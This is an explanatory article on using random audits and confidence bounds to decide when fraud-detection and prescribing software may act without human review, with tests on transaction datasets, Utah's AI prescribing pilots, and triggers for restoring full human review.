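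A random audit avoids both problems. In a sample of 2,000 approved payments, the bank would expect to find six frauds, which gives the right estimate of 0.3% and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 0.65%. Deng's rule requires every payment within an automated group to have the same known chance of being audited, whether or not it is fraudulent, so analysts can't replace a dull case with a suspicious one.

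### Tests on past transactions

Deng tested the rule on three public datasets of past transactions. IEEE-CIS contains online payments, ULB-Worldline contains two days of European card payments, and Elliptic++ contains cryptocurrency transactions labeled for money laundering. All the outcomes were already known, so Deng simulated the audits by revealing a random share of the outcomes after a delay of three periods. A period was a day in IEEE-CIS, an hour in ULB-Worldline and one of the dataset's time steps in Elliptic++.

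On the first test day in IEEE-CIS, for example, the rule could use 6,643 audited payments below one candidate threshold. They were 15 days old on average, and 85 (1.28%) were fraudulent. The upper bound on the fraud rate was 1.906%, so with no drift allowance, payments below the threshold qualified for automatic approval under a 2% limit. The system approved 2,777 payments that day, of which 41 (1.48%) were fraudulent.

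The next table gives the averages with no drift allowance. The extra audits are checks of transactions that the system had already decided automatically.

| Dataset | Test period | Limit on fraud among approvals | Automated | Decided by hand | Extra audits | Total human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 112 days | 2% | 84.4% | 15.6% | 8.5% | 24.1% |
| ULB-Worldline | 24 hours | 0.1% | 67.4% | 32.6% | 13.4% | 46.0% |
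| Elliptic++ | 12 time steps | 2% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 24.4% | 43.1% |

Nearly all of these automated decisions were approvals. Only Elliptic++ provided enough evidence for automatic blocking. When Deng replaced the classifier with a simpler model, the three automation rates fell to 35.6%, 52.7% and 36.4%.

The bank can keep the error rate among approvals under the limit and still approve a large share of all fraud. In IEEE-CIS, only about 1.4% of automatic approvals were fraudulent, but these made up roughly a third of all fraud in the test period. The rule also counts a small fraud the same as a large one. In ULB-Worldline, fraud's share of the approved money was about three times its share of the approved payments.

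### A one-time approval did about as well

Deng also tested a one-time approval, with thresholds set from audits before the test period and never revised. The table compares it with the repeated audits, again with no drift allowance. An action-period is one automatic action, approving or blocking, in one period.

| | IEEE-CIS | ULB-Worldline | Elliptic++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud among approvals, one-time | 1.30% | 0.018% | 1.99% |
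| Fraud among approvals, repeated | 1.39% | 0.014% | 1.93% |
| Action-periods over the limit, one-time | 3.9% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| Action-periods over the limit, repeated | 6.2% | 0.6% | 19.6% |
| Human review, one-time | 26.3% | 29.1% | 39.4% |
| Human review, repeated | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |

The one-time approval kept the pooled error rate under the limit in all three datasets. Repeating the audits made little difference to the errors and took more reviewer time in two of the three. The comparison understates how much reviewer time a one-time approval saves, because Deng included the same monitoring audits in its total. An organization that stopped checking after the approval would have reviewed only 18%, 11% and 13% of transactions.

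On Elliptic++, however, the pooled rate was barely under the limit, and 20.8% of action-periods exceeded it. This could happen even if the error rate was constant. The system approved around 900 transactions per time step, so a constant rate of 2% would produce about 18 errors, give or take four. With a true rate so close to the limit, nearly half the approval periods would exceed it by chance. Deng's guarantee applies to the underlying error rate, so individual batches can still go over the limit.

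The tests were also short, lasting 16 weeks on IEEE-CIS and a day on ULB-Worldline. They are good evidence that a careful one-time approval can work over such periods on data like these, but they can't show whether it would still work after a year. Deng also used the three datasets in earlier stages of the research, so the results don't independently confirm the rule.

### The drift allowance decides the result

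All the results so far assume that the error rate can't rise between the audit and the decision. The next table shows how much automation remained when Deng allowed for some drift. The drift is expressed as a share of the error limit per period.

| Allowed drift per period | IEEE-CIS | ULB-Worldline | Elliptic++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of the limit | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| 0.5% | 71.1% | 56.5% | 77.9% |
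| 1% | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
| 2.5% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |
| 5% | 0% | 0.3% | 26.9% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In IEEE-CIS, allowing for a rise in the error rate of 0.05 percentage points a day ended nearly all automation. The evidence was about 15 days old, so the allowance came to about 0.75 percentage points, more than a third of the 2% limit.

If the allowance is set too low, the rule can approve many unsafe systems. In a separate simulation, Deng tested systems whose true error rate was slightly above the limit. The rule wrongly approved at most 4.1% of them with the correct allowance, up to 60.6% with half that allowance, and up to 99.96% with none. Setting the allowance 50% too high nearly eliminated wrong approvals, but it also cut the share of safe systems that passed from 29.5% to 1.2%.

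An organization would therefore like to estimate the allowance from its own history. Deng tried this by using audits from before the test period to calculate how much the error rate might have risen from one period to the next. The typical upper bounds were 8 to 16 times the error limit. For IEEE-CIS, that would mean a possible rise of 16 percentage points in one day, which would rule out all automation. Each period contained so few audited cases that the confidence intervals were too wide to set a useful allowance.

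A planned stress test also failed. It used BAF, a set of one million synthetic bank account applications. Deng had specified in advance that automation should stop once the allowed drift reached 10% of the limit per period, but the system still automated 99.2% of decisions. Periods in BAF are months, and the evidence was about one month old, so the drift allowance used up only a tenth of the limit. In IEEE-CIS, periods are days, and the same 10% added up over 15 days to more than the whole limit.

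The rule didn't behave as predicted, but that doesn't show it approved an unsafe system. Only 1.3% of the applications in the BAF test period were fraudulent, so approving all of them would have met the 2% limit. The test does show that a percentage per period is meaningless without the length of the period and the age of the evidence.

It may be more practical to calculate the fastest drift an approval could tolerate, and then ask whether faster drift is plausible. For the IEEE-CIS threshold described earlier, the gap between the bound and the limit was 0.094 percentage points and the evidence was 15.2 days old. The approval could therefore tolerate a rise of about 0.006 points a day, or 0.2 points a month. A fraud manager who has seen the error rate rise faster than that should not accept the approval. This calculation doesn't predict how fast the error rate will change, but it is easier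 to discuss than an abstract allowance.

### The cost in reviewer time

On that first IEEE-CIS day, analysts would have decided 490 payments by hand and audited another 308 that the system had approved. At five minutes each, these 798 reviews take about 67 hours, compared with 272 hours for reviewing all 3,267 payments. The audits account for 26 of the 67 hours.

Auditing less doesn't always reduce human review. In another comparison on IEEE-CIS, Deng found that total human review was 27.0% at an audit rate of 5%, 23.2% at 10% and 37.6% at 30%. At 5%, there was too little evidence to automate as many payments, so analysts decided more of them. At 30%, the audits took most of the time.

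These audit rates are high partly because the datasets are small and Deng tests so many thresholds. An organization that automates a million decisions a month and needs 500 checks would audit only 0.05% of them.

Slow audit results also reduce automation, because fewer results are available and those available are older. When Deng audited 10% of ULB-Worldline payments, the evidence supported automation 25.4% of the time if results arrived immediately and 2.9% of the time if they took seven hours. Paying for faster investigations can therefore be worth more than paying for additional ones.

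### Widening automation by score

An organization can automate in stages, starting with the cases the classifier scores as safest and extending automation as evidence accumulates. Analysts still decide the next group of cases by hand, so the organization can get evidence about that group without paying for extra audits. To do this, it needs to record the classifier's score for each case and ensure that the analysts' decisions are good enough to serve as a reference standard.

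Deng's rule tests the whole automated group each time, so a group of added cases with too many errors can pass. If a bank automatically approves 90,000 payments with a fraud rate of 0.5% and adds 10,000 more with a rate of 10%, the combined rate of 1.45% still meets a 2% limit. The bank should also check the added cases separately, as with any lowered threshold.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which software from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. According to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026),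 the second-stage reviews are daily, and the software can prescribe only creams and other topical treatments, to adults whose acne isn't severe.

If physicians find no errors in the first 100 patients, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. After 500 patients without an error, it is about 0.6%. News reports differ on where the second stage ends. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* says it covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would bring the total to 600 and lower the bound to 0.5%. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, counts prescriptions instead of patients. This could matter more than the extra 100 patients, because several prescriptions for one patient aren't independent cases.

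A record with no errors is unlikely if every disagreement counts as an error. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in earlier cases. If 4% draw an objection, the chance of no objections in 100 patients is under 2%. Four objections in 100 would give an upper bound of 8.9% on the error rate, and 20 in 500 would give 5.8%. Many objections may concern a choice between two acceptable creams, so the pilot needs to define errors in a way that separates those objections from harmful prescriptions. Automation bias could also make physicians object too rarely.

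Approval beforehand can stop a wrong prescription from reaching the patient. Daily review can cut the treatment short after it has begun. A weekly sample leaves most wrong prescriptions in place and mainly helps to estimate how common they are. At 20 patients a week (an invented figure), physicians would need 15 weeks to check 300.

That risk may be acceptable for acne creams. Patients also have weekly check-ins, and according to KSL, the company refers those who aren't improving to a clinician. These check-ins can reveal mistakes that a physician reading the original file would miss.

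### Conditions for moving to the next stage

Reaching a certain number of patients is not by itself a reason to reduce supervision, because a system that makes many errors would reach it too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a tool ordinarily has to reach a numeric rate of agreement with clinicians before it moves to lighter monitoring, and that it can't advance if it misses a benchmark. The company can propose the benchmarks, but the state must approve them. For a statistical guarantee, the benchmark would have to apply to the confidence bound instead of the observed rate.

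Utah changed its conditions for an earlier pilot, in which software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The pilot could originally move to its second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications needs its own 250. The change is sensible, because 250 error-free renewals of common blood pressure drugs would be little evidence that the software handles antidepressants correctly. With 250 error-free cases in a group, the upper bound on that group's error rate is 1.2%. If five groups had shared the 250 equally, each would have had 50 cases and a bound of 5.8%.

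About three months after the launch, a practitioner still had to authorize every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also requires monthly reports of how often physicians agreed with the software, with separate rates for the renewals it accepted and those it refused. The separate rates are useful because an audit of accepted renewals alone would miss patients wrongly refused their medication.

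After the first phases, physicians check a random sample of about 10% of renewals, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. For a medication group with 40 renewals a month, that means four checks a month, so reaching 149 checks would take about three years. A minimum number of checks per group would protect patients on rarely prescribed drugs better than a fixed percentage.

### When to return to full review

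An organization should decide in advance what will end or suspend automation, because managers who have come to depend on it may explain away bad results. The simplest trigger is expiry. If the upper bound plus the drift allowance exceeds the limit, the affected cases go back to people, even if nobody has found a new error. The same rule applies when reviewers fall behind and the evidence gets too old. Utah's agreements also expire. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla 12 months, and the state can extend a pilot at most twice, by 12 months each time.

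A long rolling average would dilute sudden failures, so an organization needs a second trigger to catch them. An organization that checks 100 random decisions a week and normally has an error rate of 0.5% could suspend automation whenever a week's sample contains four or more errors. This rule would cause a false alarm about once in 600 weeks. If the error rate jumped to 5%, each week's sample would have a 74% chance of setting off the alarm. If it rose to only 2%, the chance would be 14%, so the organization would still need the pooled results to detect smaller increases.

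Some events justify a suspension before anyone has counted errors:

- A single error that causes serious harm, until someone has found the cause and checked similar cases.
- A large change in the inputs, such as missing laboratory results or a sudden rise in flags. The change may be harmless, but it casts doubt on the assumed limit on drift.
- A fault in the audit itself, such as an incomplete log or reviewers who chose their own cases.
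- A new version or a new use that the existing audit doesn't cover.

The response can be limited to the affected cases. Deng's rule returns only the unsupported scores to analysts, and Utah removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from Doctronic's list while the pilot continued. Under full review, people check every case, which produces evidence quickly, so a system that has recovered can soon qualify again.

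Full human review is possible only if the organization still has enough reviewers. In Deng's ULB-Worldline tests, humans reviewed 46% of cases on average, but in at least one period in 20 they had to review all of them. An organization that staffs for the average would have a backlog in those periods, and one that dismissed its reviewers after the first audit would have nobody to take over. Either would then have to delay decisions or keep using a system it no longer had grounds to trust. Before automating, an organization should decide which cases can wait and keep enough trained reviewers for those that can't.
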